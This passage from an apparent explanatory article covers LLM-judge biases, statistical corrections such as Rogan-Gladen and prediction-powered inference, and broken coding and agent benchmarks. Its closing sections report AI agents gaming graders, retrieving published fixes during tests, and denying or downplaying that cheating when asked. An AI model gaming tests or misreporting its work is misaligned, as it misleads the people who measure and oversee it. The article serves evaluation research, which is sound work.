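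Judges may favour their own outputs partly because they recognise them. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) asked judges to guess whether they had written each output, and found much stronger self-preference where they recognised their own work. Familiar wording did not explain all of the effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed stylistic clues by having judges rate selections instead of written text. Self-preference disappeared when the judges had no information about the author. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another model's lowered it, regardless of who had made it. This is a reason to remove model names before grading, although doing so won't hide a recognisable style.

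### Citations and polish

A judge can also prefer an answer because it looks authoritative. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) describes tests in which a wrong answer has invented citations and scholarly jargon, or has neat headings and equations while the correct answer is in plain text. Because one answer is known to be wrong, any verdict for it is clearly a mistake.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested judges on answers of equal quality. Their benchmark, TraceJudgeBench, includes 200 pairs of answers to questions that require facts from several documents. The answers in each pair have the same content, but one also displays source titles, citation markers or quoted evidence. GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. Most of the remaining verdicts were ties, which is the correct result.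 Source labels alone had a strong effect, and extra length did not explain the result.

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore citations. Zhao and colleagues tried five prompts, from a simple request for the better answer to a strict rule against rewarding presentation. On a set of 100 pairs in which the uncited answer was slightly more specific, GPT-5.5 chose the cited answer 50.5% of the time with the simple prompt and never with the strictest. The 50.5% figure overstates the harm of the original bias, because most of the verdicts should have been ties: the two human annotators agreed that the uncited answer was better in only one of the 100 pairs.

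The strictest prompt did worse than the simple one on another 100 pairs, where the answers did differ in quality. Both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step in the evidence. Both annotators preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. With the simple prompt, GPT-5.5 and Claude chose it every time, despite the other answer's citations. With the strictest prompt, GPT-5.5 chose it 2% of the time and Claude 11%, and nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

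The strictest prompt helps explain this collapse, because it told judges to declare a tie whenever the final answers were equally correct, even if one had better support. The second-strictest prompt is a fairer test because it let judges separate two correct answers by how complete their support was. With it, Claude chose the better answer 71.5% of the time and DeepSeek 79%. On 50 pairs about company finances, Claude was right 94% of the time but DeepSeek only 46%. Telling judges to ignore presentation can therefore make them miss real differences, but how many they miss depends on the judge and the task.

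Checking that a judge still rejects incorrect answers would not reveal this loss. When one answer in a pair was incorrect, the three judges chose the correct one at least 93% of the time, even with strict prompts. A team that changes its judge's instructions also needs to test them on pairs where both answers are correct and one is moderately better.

Zhao and colleagues recovered most of the lost distinctions by splitting each evaluation into two calls. The first call removes the citations and records each answer's conclusion, supporting facts, reasoning and gaps. The second compares the records. With this method, the three judges chose the better answer 97% to 100% of the time, at 5.3 to 5.9 times the price of a single call. The first call may be doing some of the grading, because it already notes missing evidence.

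Favouring answers with citations is a bias only if citations don't matter to the quality being measured. If a shop wants customers to be able to check an answer against its returns policy, a link to the policy makes the answer better, and the judge should reward it. But a judge that rewards any link, even one to the wrong page, is still biased.

### Which biases have shrunk

The best evidence of how bias has changed comes from running the same tests on old and new judges. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested two models from an earlier study, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, and five from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They added an irrelevant feature to a prompt, such as a fake citation, and measured how often the verdict changed. To avoid counting random inconsistency as bias, they also sent each original prompt twice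 and subtracted the share of verdicts that changed between the two runs.

Position bias had almost disappeared in the 2026 models. Length bias had reversed, and the newer judges tended to mark padded answers down. Lukassen and colleagues padded the better answer in some pairs and the worse one in others, so they could see that this penalty can also cause errors. The newer judges reacted to citations and emotional tone at least as strongly as before.

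The instructions may explain part of this pattern. Every judge's prompt included instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names. Newer models may have improved on order and length because they follow instructions better. If so, a team whose prompt doesn't mention order or length could see less improvement.

Cheaper judges could also bring back old biases. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed verdict instead of writing text. These models cost about one thirty-seventh as much as the 2026 LLM judges. All eight changed verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers, and a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42% when they rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone.

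None of these studies shows that self-preference has shrunk. Lukassen and colleagues left it out because typed decision models don't write answers they could favour, and the other researchers used different tests on different generations of models. Greater ability may even make it worse. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, Roytburg and colleagues found that self-preference rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points at 3 billion parameters to 19.3 at 72 billion. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but were more likely to favour the wrong answers they did give.

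## Correcting a biased judge with human labels

A team can tell its judge to ignore citations or length, but such instructions can make other verdicts less accurate, and the judge may have biases that nobody has noticed. The team can instead leave the judge as it is, have people grade some of the same answers, and use the disagreements to adjust the final score. Statisticians call these shared answers the calibration set. The adjustment treats the human labels as correct, so it reproduces any mistakes or unsettled standards in them.

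### Working backwards from the judge's score

Two rates describe the errors of a pass-or-fail judge. Sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good answers that it passes, and specificity, q₀, is the share of bad answers that it fails. If a chatbot's true pass rate is t, the judge correctly passes a share q₁t of all its answers and wrongly passes a share (1 − q₀)(1 − t). Adding these gives

expected raw score = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t) = (q₀ + q₁ − 1)t + (1 − q₀)

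Suppose the shop's judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 70% of bad ones. If a chatbot's true pass rate is t, its raw score is 0.6t + 0.3. A chatbot with a true pass rate of 60% will score 66%, and one with a true rate of 80% will score 78%, so a gap of 20 points shrinks to 12. At a true rate of 75%, the wrong passes and wrong fails cancel out. The judge's scores are too high below that rate and too low above it.

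Solving the equation for t gives

t = (raw score + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It converts the raw score of 78% back into 80%. It also corrects the original judge's 86% to 80%, using that judge's sensitivity of 158/160 and specificity of 26/40.

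The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often. When J is 0, the raw score contains no information about quality and the formula divides by zero. When J is 0.6, each extra point of true quality adds only 0.6 points to the raw score. Dividing by 0.6 corrects for this, but it also magnifies any error in the raw score.

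A single pair of rates may not be enough if the judge is accurate about deliveries but not about refunds. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) describes an alternative that builds the judge's error rates into the estimation itself and can use different rates for different groups of answers.

### How much uncertainty the correction adds

In practice the team has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the calibration set, and errors in those estimates carry over into the corrected score. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give its approximate variance as

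[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − t)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + t²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁]/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the raw score, n is the number of answers behind it, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the calibration set. Running the judge on more answers reduces only the first term. The other two shrink only when people grade more answers.

Suppose the shop's staff label 200 answers chosen at random and find 160 good and 40 bad, and the judge grades so many other answers that the first term is negligible. The corrected score then has a standard error of 4.0 points. The pass rate among the staff's 200 labels has a standard error of 2.8 points, so although the correction removes the judge's bias, the shop would have got a more precise estimate by using the labels alone.

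Lee and colleagues found the same problem with seven real judges, which they tested on data from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between answers from two anonymous models. For every judge, the corrected score had a higher variance than an estimate from the human labels alone, although stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 came closer. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark for judges, GPT-4.1-mini was good enough for the correction to help. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for this method to beat the human labels alone when the true pass rate is 50%, which is the best case. When the true pass rate is 80%, both must be above 89%.

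With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a tenth of the Chatbot Arena comparisons as the calibration set, the correction brought the average bias close to zero for all six models tested. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of trials, but their average widths ranged from 18 to 27 percentage points, so they will seldom separate two models of similar quality.

Lee and colleagues say that about 200 calibration labels give an interval less than 10 points wide in one of their examples. This seems too optimistic. Their formula gives a width of about 13 points for 100 good and 100 bad answers, and it takes about 180 of each to get below 10. Even these intervals are narrow partly because they can't extend below zero. The judge in the example has the same error rates as the shop's and passes 30% of answers, as it would if every answer were bad, so the corrected score is zero. For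 the shop's chatbot, 200 labels leave an interval nearly 16 points wide.

They also suggest choosing the mix of good and bad answers in the calibration set that makes the interval shortest. This can help when the two error rates contribute very unequally to the uncertainty. In the shop's case, the best mix would reduce the standard error only from 4.0 points to 3.9.

### Prediction-powered inference

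The Rogan-Gladen method can do worse than the human labels alone because it uses the labels only to learn the judge's error rates. It ignores the fact that the staff passed 80% of a random sample, which is already a good estimate of the true pass rate. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses this information:

estimate = judge's pass rate on the other answers + (human pass rate − judge's pass rate, both on the calibration set)

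Suppose the staff pass 160 of the 200 calibration answers and the judge passes 156 of the same 200. The judge is 2 percentage points too strict on balance. If it passes 77% of the remaining answers, the corrected estimate is 79%.

A later version, PPI++, also decides how much to rely on the judge:

estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on the other answers − judge's pass rate on the calibration set)

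Setting the weight λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best weight depends on how closely the judge's verdicts match the human labels. For the shop, it is 0.56. With a large enough sample, PPI++ is never less precise than using the human labels alone. The table compares the methods for the shop's 200 labels, again assuming the judge has graded a very large number of other answers.

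| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 2.8 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | 4.0 points |
| PPI | 2.6 points |
| PPI++ | 2.3 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) derives general conditions under which PPI-type methods have lower variance than Rogan-Gladen.

PPI's extra precision depends on the calibration set being a random sample of the answers under evaluation. Suppose the shop calibrates its judge on an old chatbot with a true pass rate of 60%. The judge gives it 66%, so PPI subtracts 6 points. The new chatbot has a true rate of 80% and a raw score of 78%, so subtracting 6 points gives 72%, which is further from the true rate than the raw score was. Rogan-Gladen gives 80%, because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Lee and colleagues ran simulations where the calibration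 answers had a different true pass rate from the test answers, and found that Rogan-Gladen remained accurate on average but PPI did not.

### Small calibration sets

Many teams report that their judge agrees well with people and then analyse its raw scores as if people had given them. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated this practice with systems of equal quality and judges with various biases. With pass-or-fail grades and a kappa of 0.81 between judge and people, tests on the raw scores gave false alarms in about 37% of cases instead of the intended 5%.

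For scores on a scale from 1 to 5, the false alarms were most common when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, which researchers usually describe as almost perfect. This is probably because a judge with little random error produces precise scores, so even a slight preference for one system, which more random error would have hidden, looks statistically significant. Tests corrected with PPI kept the false alarm rate close to 5% for every kind of score Arawjo tried.

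In one example with artificial data, Arawjo shows how a correction can reverse a conclusion. A student adds rules for plain writing to a feedback tool, which makes its feedback 1.5 points better on a 25-point scale, but also shorter. The judge favours longer feedback, and across 60 practice sessions it scores the new version 0.08 points lower than the old one. Despite this bias, its agreement with the student's own labels is high, at 0.83. Correcting the scores with 15 labelled sessions gives an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval from 0.53 to 2.32.

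Arawjo's software package, evalstats, refuses to report corrected results with fewer than 15 human labels for each system, and Arawjo recommends at least 30. The benefit of adding a judge depends on ρ, the correlation between its scores and the human ones:

effective number of labels = L/(1 − ρ²(1 − L/N))

where L is the number of human labels and N is the total number of answers. If ρ² is 0.4, then 30 labels among 1,000 answers are worth about 49. Arawjo treats 0.4 as the minimum to aim for, and considers a judge with a ρ² below 0.2 not worth using.

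Thirty labels may be enough for an interval that contains the true value as often as it should, but the interval will still be wide. At a pass rate of 80%, even 49 effective labels leave a standard error of 5.7 percentage points. Harder statistical questions need more labels. In *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*, Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) used labels from language models to estimate how several features of a text relate to an outcome. They found that corrections became unstable with fewer than 200 expert labels. Above that number, PPI and design-based supervised learning both had smaller errors on average than the expert labels alone. Design-based supervised learning did best overall, but on one of the four datasets it did worse than the expert labels alone, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

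The team should label a random sample of answers, because labelling only the interesting or easy ones gives a false picture of the judge's errors. It should also keep these answers separate from any it used to improve the judge's prompt, or the judge will seem more accurate than it is on new answers. If a judge and a person agree on all 30 labelled answers, they could still disagree on nearly 10% of answers in general, but PPI would treat the judge as perfect. To account for this, Arawjo suggests adding two invented disagreements to the labelled answers, one in each direction, and disclosing them.

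### Using one calibration set for two models

Labelling a new calibration set for every model is expensive, but reusing error rates measured on one model can rank models wrongly, because the judge's error rates may differ between them. Suppose the shop is choosing between two models, and the judge passes 90% of good answers from each. Model A has a true pass rate of 70%, and the judge fails 70% of its bad answers. Model B has a true pass rate of 66%, but the judge fails only 50% of its bad answers because they are more convincing. Model A scores 0.70 × 0.9 + 0.30 × 0.3, or 72%, and model B scores 0.66 × 0.9 + 0.34 × 0.5, or 76.4%, so the worse model scores 4.4 points higher.

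If the shop corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on model A, model A's score becomes 70%, which is right, but model B's becomes 77.3%. Model B's false lead grows to 7.3 points because the formula divides the difference between the raw scores by 0.6. Using the judge's specificity on model B, which is 50%, would have given model B the correct score of 66%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found larger errors of this kind on real data. The study compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of difficult multiple-choice questions. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct option. On the biology questions, Gemma's true lead was 4.8 points. The table shows two judges' estimates of that lead, in points.

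| Method | Mistral Large | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's calibration set for both | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen, a separate set for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a separate set for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With the shared calibration set, the 95% intervals lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Separate sets fixed this, but the Rogan-Gladen intervals became too wide to be useful, from −64 to +53 points for Mistral Large. The judges were very poor at assessing Gemma's reasoning. Mistral Large's Youden's J was 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's.

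PPI++ estimated the direction of the lead correctly but exaggerated its size about threefold. When a judge is this poor, PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels (here, the benchmark's answer key). Both judges' results also used the same random split of questions into calibration and test sets, so an unlucky split could have pushed both estimates too high. Their similarity is therefore weak evidence of a fault in the method.

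PPI++ doesn't solve the problem of sharing a calibration set between models. Fiedler proves that adapting PPI++ to use one model's calibration set for another makes it identical to Rogan-Gladen.

Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J and the difference between the two. A large difference, as in biology, is a warning against sharing a calibration set, but a small one doesn't make sharing safe. On the mathematics questions, the models were only 0.3 points apart, and chance could explain the difference in J. Shared calibration still put Gemma 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and neither interval included zero.

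A judge can also favour one model without any difference in J. If it is more lenient towards model B, perhaps because of B's style, its sensitivity may rise from 90% to 100% while its specificity falls from 70% to 60%. J stays at 0.6, but the shared correction makes B's score almost 17 points too high. A team should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately, which means labelling some answers from both models and losing part of the saving from sharing a correction.

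### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

If a team does collect new labels for each model, there is a mathematical limit on how many a judge can save. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, consider pass-or-fail grades. People label a random sample of a model's answers, and the judge grades those and any number of others, drawn independently from the same population. Let b be the model's true pass rate, and let AG be the probability that the judge's verdict on one of its answers matches the human label. They prove that

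if 0.5 ≤ AG ≤ b, then ρ² ≤ 0.5

where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. They also prove that no unbiased method can make the human labels worth more than 1/(1 − ρ²) times their number. Together, these results mean that a judge no more accurate than the model it grades can at best double the value of the labels. An evaluation that needs 1,000 labels without a judge will need at least 500 with one, however many verdicts the judge gives.

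Suppose a model gives 90 good answers out of 100, and a judge grades ten of the 100 wrongly. In the best case, the judge fails all ten bad answers and also ten good ones. Only half of its fails are then correct, and each human label is as useful as 1.8 labels would be without the judge. If the judge instead passes five bad answers and fails five good ones, each label is only as useful as 1.25. A judge that passed every answer would also be wrong on ten, but it would add no information to the human labels.

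In practice, the savings were usually smaller than the limit. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain for several judges on MMLU and for GPT-4 on MT-Bench. With pass-or-fail verdicts, the gain exceeded two only when leading models of the time graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a verdict helped a little. For judges that give probabilities, they prove the limit of two only for PPI, not for every unbiased method.

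The same work explains why a judge that often agrees with people may still rank models poorly. A judge that agrees with people on 85% of answers can be up to 15 points too generous to one model and 15 points too harsh on another. In the worst case, it could reverse the ranking of two models that are nearly 30 points apart. For example, suppose the judge's own answers serve as the answer key for yes-or-no questions, and the models under test get everything right that the judge does and more. Each extra correct answer is then marked as a mistake, so the best model comes last.

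The limit applies only when the judge is no more accurate than the model. This is most likely when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it, as with exam questions. The savings can be larger if judging is much easier than answering, or if a team has enough data to train a specialised judge. The shop's judge correctly assesses 86% of answers from a chatbot with an 80% pass rate, so the limit doesn't apply, but each label is still worth only 1.5. The judge that gave the chatbot a pass rate of 86% was right 92% of the time, and would make each label worth 2.2.

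The proof also assumes that the team chooses answers to label purely at random. Dividing the questions into groups and sampling from each might do somewhat better, but in the researchers' experiments with leading models, adding a judge to this kind of sampling rarely gained more than a factor of two. The limit also does not cover methods that accept some bias in exchange for less noise. A team can avoid new labels by reusing a calibration set from another model, but only by assuming that the judge's error rates are the same for both models.

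### Correcting a judge without human labels

Without human labels, a team can't tell how wrong a judge's score is. A raw score of 72% could come from a perfect judge and a true pass rate of 72%. It could also come from a judge with 90% sensitivity if its specificity is 70% and the true pass rate is 70%, or if its specificity is 50% and the true pass rate is 55%.

Comparisons between pairs of answers might seem to offer a way out, because the team can record each answer's length and estimate how strongly the judge favours long ones. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that this doesn't work. They analyse a standard model in which

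log-odds that the judge prefers A to B = (quality of A − quality of B) + c × (x of A − x of B) + κ

Here x is a feature such as elaborate wording, c is the judge's preference for it, and κ is its preference for the answer it sees first. Suppose A is elaborate (x = 1), B is terse (x = 0), order has no effect, and the judge prefers A 73% of the time, which is log-odds of 1. A could be better by 1 with no bias, the answers could be equally good with a bias of 1, or A could be worse by 1 with a bias of 2. Adding any amount to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting it from c leaves all the predictions unchanged, so no number of comparisons can separate quality from bias. The researchers checked this on 48 sets of real verdicts and found that 26 times as many comparisons provided no further information about c. Position bias can be separated from quality because the same two answers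 can appear in both orders.

Software meant to remove length bias from such data has to add an assumption to produce a result. The version Xu and colleagues studied assumes that quality is unrelated to length. When they built test answers that fit this assumption, the correction helped five of the cheaper judges. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of the five best answers ranked in the top five rose from 56% to 76%. On SummEval, where longer summaries really were better, a similar correction lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

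One solution is to write the same content tersely and elaborately, and require the model to give both versions the same quality. Any preference between them must then be bias, and its size can be estimated from the data. This still depends on a judgement that the elaboration is worthless to readers. That was true in these tests, where the added phrases had no content, but a customer might value a fuller explanation of how to return a coat.

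The other solution is to collect a few trusted comparisons and apply the correction only if it agrees with them at least as well as the raw verdicts do. With 40 trusted comparisons, this rule applied the correction in 59% of the trials where it was appropriate. With ten or more, it never applied the correction in a trial where length was a real sign of quality. However, the 6,000 trials for each number of comparisons reused only 60 sets of answers, so the rule could still wrongly apply the correction on up to 6% of new sets. Xu and colleagues allow the trusted comparisons to come from a stronger model as well as from people, but if that model shares the cheap judge's preference for elaborate answers, checking against its verdicts could lead to accepting the wrong ranking.

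## Faulty tasks and scores that measure something else

The corrections for a biased judge all assume that the reference labels are right. If they are wrong, even a perfectly consistent grader will repeat the same errors on every run. Suppose the shop grades its 200 recorded questions with a program that checks the refund period in each answer against an answer key, but ten entries in the key still give the old period of 60 days instead of the current 30. Every chatbot that follows the current policy loses 5 percentage points on every run, while a chatbot whose search function fetches the outdated page is marked correct on those ten questions.

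Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound agent benchmark. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. Outcome validity means that the grader passes an attempt if and only if the agent completed the task. They checked ten popular benchmarks and found that seven violated the first condition and seven the second.

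These errors made some scores too low and others too high. In OSWorld, which tests agents on everyday computer use, 13 of the 46 web browser tasks had stopped working because the websites had changed. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the browser tasks by 28 points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks could cause. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast code for GPUs, ran the code on too narrow a range of inputs and overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points.

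### OpenAI's audits of two coding benchmarks

SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 software issues that supplied much of the evidence on variation between runs, was meant to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original set, and kept 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second check, on 138 of those 500 that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

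The tests are too strict in 35.5% of the audited problems. In one problem, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses another name fails immediately. In another 18.8%, the tests check for work that isn't in the description. One description covers a single fault in a mathematics library, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

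OpenAI chose problems that were hard for its model, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If those 82 were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and the best model had already scored 80.9%.

However, some models solved problems that looked almost impossible, including GPT-5.2, which solved 31. One required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of Django had introduced it. This is a sign of contamination, meaning that a benchmark's tasks or solutions were in the model's training data. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems.

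OpenAI concluded that higher scores on SWE-bench Verified no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. The audit shows that contamination exists and gives a plausible reason why it raises scores, but does not estimate by how much.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, where it had found fewer and milder signs of contamination. Within eight months, the best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited SWE-Bench Pro too, and withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

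In the audit, an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. Those tasks then went through two reviews. In one, AI agents investigated each task several times, running the tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. In this review, 200 tasks were judged broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five experienced engineers examined each task and formed a view before consulting the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

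The faults fall into four main groups:

| Fault | What goes wrong | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Working solutions fail over details that the instructions don't require | Lowers them |
| Underspecified instructions | The tests enforce a requirement that the agent could not reasonably infer | Lowers them |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete solutions pass | Raises them |
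| Misleading instructions | The agent builds something that the tests reject | Lowers them |

The true number of broken tasks could be higher, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. Weak tests are the fault most likely to have been missed, because they produce passes, which nobody has a reason to investigate. The two reviews also differed most on this fault. The engineers named it as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. The engineers' count could also be too high, because reviewers who see only suspect tasks may expect to find faults.

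### What a score of 80.3% can mean

A model that scores 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro passes 587 of the 731 tasks. By the agent review's count, 531 tasks are sound. Even if the model solved all of those, 56 of its passes, or 7.7 percentage points of its score, would still come from broken tasks. By the engineers' count, 482 tasks are sound, so the minimum is 105 passes, or 14.4 points.

Weak tests probably don't explain all of these passes. They were the main fault in about 30 tasks according to the agent review and 69 according to the engineers, which leaves at least 26 or 36 passes on tasks whose main fault should have made them harder. Some of those tasks may also have had weak tests, because the engineers often gave a task several labels. In other cases the model may have guessed the missing requirement from the surrounding code or known the original fix.

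These figures are minimums, and the model's real ability could be well below what they suggest. If it passed all 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken, it solved only 338 of the 482 sound ones, or 70%. Its success rate on sound tasks could therefore be anywhere from 70% to 100%.

Tests that are too strict or too weak have the same effects as an LLM judge's errors. Strict tests fail good work, which lowers sensitivity, and weak tests pass bad work, which lowers specificity. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 20 have tests so strict that every agent fails and ten have tests so weak that every agent passes. An agent that can solve 20% of the tasks in each group will score 24%, because it passes 14 of the 70 sound tasks and all ten weak ones. An agent that can solve 90% will score 73%. The benchmark overstates the weaker agent's ability by 4 points, understates the stronger agent's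 by 17, and shrinks the gap between them from 70 points to 49.

The ranking stays the same in this example because the faults affect both agents equally. With contamination, they may not. A model that remembers the original fix can pass an overly strict test that a better programmer fails, so a badly specified task ends up measuring memory more than skill.

Small changes in grading can also greatly affect the top of a ranking. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found incorrect solutions passed weak tests on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 positions on its public ranking wrong.

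### Passing without the intended ability

*τ-bench* (2024) is designed to test whether an agent can deal with simulated customers and use software tools while following a company's rules. Some customers ask for things the rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the agent passes if it leaves the booking database unchanged. These requests make up 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues point out that an agent that does nothing passes all of them. Such an agent scores 38% on the airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%.

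The GPT-4o agent scored 35%, below the idle agent's 38%, so it must have failed some of the tasks that an idle agent passes. But a reader who sees only "35%" would assume that the agent could handle about a third of airline customers, when it may have earned much of that score by leaving bookings alone. Publishing the idle agent's score beside the others would warn readers of this. Requiring the agent to explain the refusal to the customer would fix the tasks.

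*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes a procedure in which GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 read failed τ-bench airline runs, together with the rules and the answer key, and decide whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. This can find tasks that unfairly lower scores, but it would miss the idle agent's passes because it covers only failed runs.

τ-bench also had a leak. For Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, running nine models on nine benchmarks cost about $40,000. An automated search of the records then revealed that one of τ-bench's official scaffolds included real tasks from the benchmark among its worked examples. The researchers had to discard the results from that scaffold, which they had already paid for.

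### Cheating during a test

Agents can also find answers while a test is under way. CAISI, the AI testing centre at NIST, calls this solution contamination. Unlike contamination in training, it can happen even if the benchmark is newer than the model. CAISI uses the term grader gaming for attempts that pass the automated check without doing the intended task. When CAISI searched its old records in late 2025, successful cases seemed fairly rare on most of its benchmarks. For example, o4-mini passed five of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks by gaming the tests, which raised its score by about 1 percentage point.

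Later studies found much more cheating. The security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises and checked every attempt. Its paper, *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), reports that 37.1% of passes under the ordinary instructions involved cheating. Excluding those passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The paper compares the 37.1% with an earlier NIST finding of 0.3%, but NIST's figure is a share of all attempts. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's figure is about 15%, some 50 times NIST's. Forbidding the models to cheat reduced cheating overall but made four of them cheat more.

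*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that every model tried to cheat in the institute's hacking tests. Across five models, attempts occurred in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). AISI reviews the records by hand before it publishes a capability result, and as far as it knows, no successful cheating has inflated its figures. It also found that models, when asked, did not consistently acknowledge cheating and described it as wrong less than half the time.

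Cheating rates can differ greatly between models. In December 2026, the safety-testing company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's cheating rate over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported a rate of 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

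An evaluator can't simply subtract these rates from scores on other benchmarks. Gray Swan counts some behaviour that would not raise a score, such as when an agent asked to free up shared storage deleted a file that another team was using. The opportunities to cheat also differ between benchmarks. But because the rates vary between models, an evaluator can't assume that cheating raises two models' scores equally. Suppose two models can each solve 50 of 100 tasks honestly. If one passes 1 of the remaining tasks by cheating and the other passes 30, they will score 51% and 80%.

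Detecting the cheating does not settle how to score it. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR got three very different answers:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
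| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success credits the model with an ability it did not show. Counting it as failure, which is METR's usual rule, assumes the model could not have done the task honestly, though it may only have taken an easier route. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions, but it left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

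An audit by the company Cursor suggests that models can often solve the tasks on which they cheat. Cursor has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells a coding model that competes with those of the large laboratories and promotes its own private benchmark. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 87.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, and that in 63% of its passes it had retrieved the published fix instead of working one out. Those passes accounted for about 55 points of the score. When Cursor restricted access to the fixes, the score fell by only 14.1 points, to 73.0%, so the model could apparently solve about three-quarters of those tasks unaided.

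Cursor's own model lost 20.7 points under the same restrictions, more than any other in the study, so the audit doesn't flatter that model, though it does support the company's case for private benchmarks. Even the restricted score of 73.0% is higher than the 65.9% of tasks that OpenAI's engineers did not mark as broken, so retrieved fixes cannot explain every pass on a broken task.

### When the tasks don't match the name

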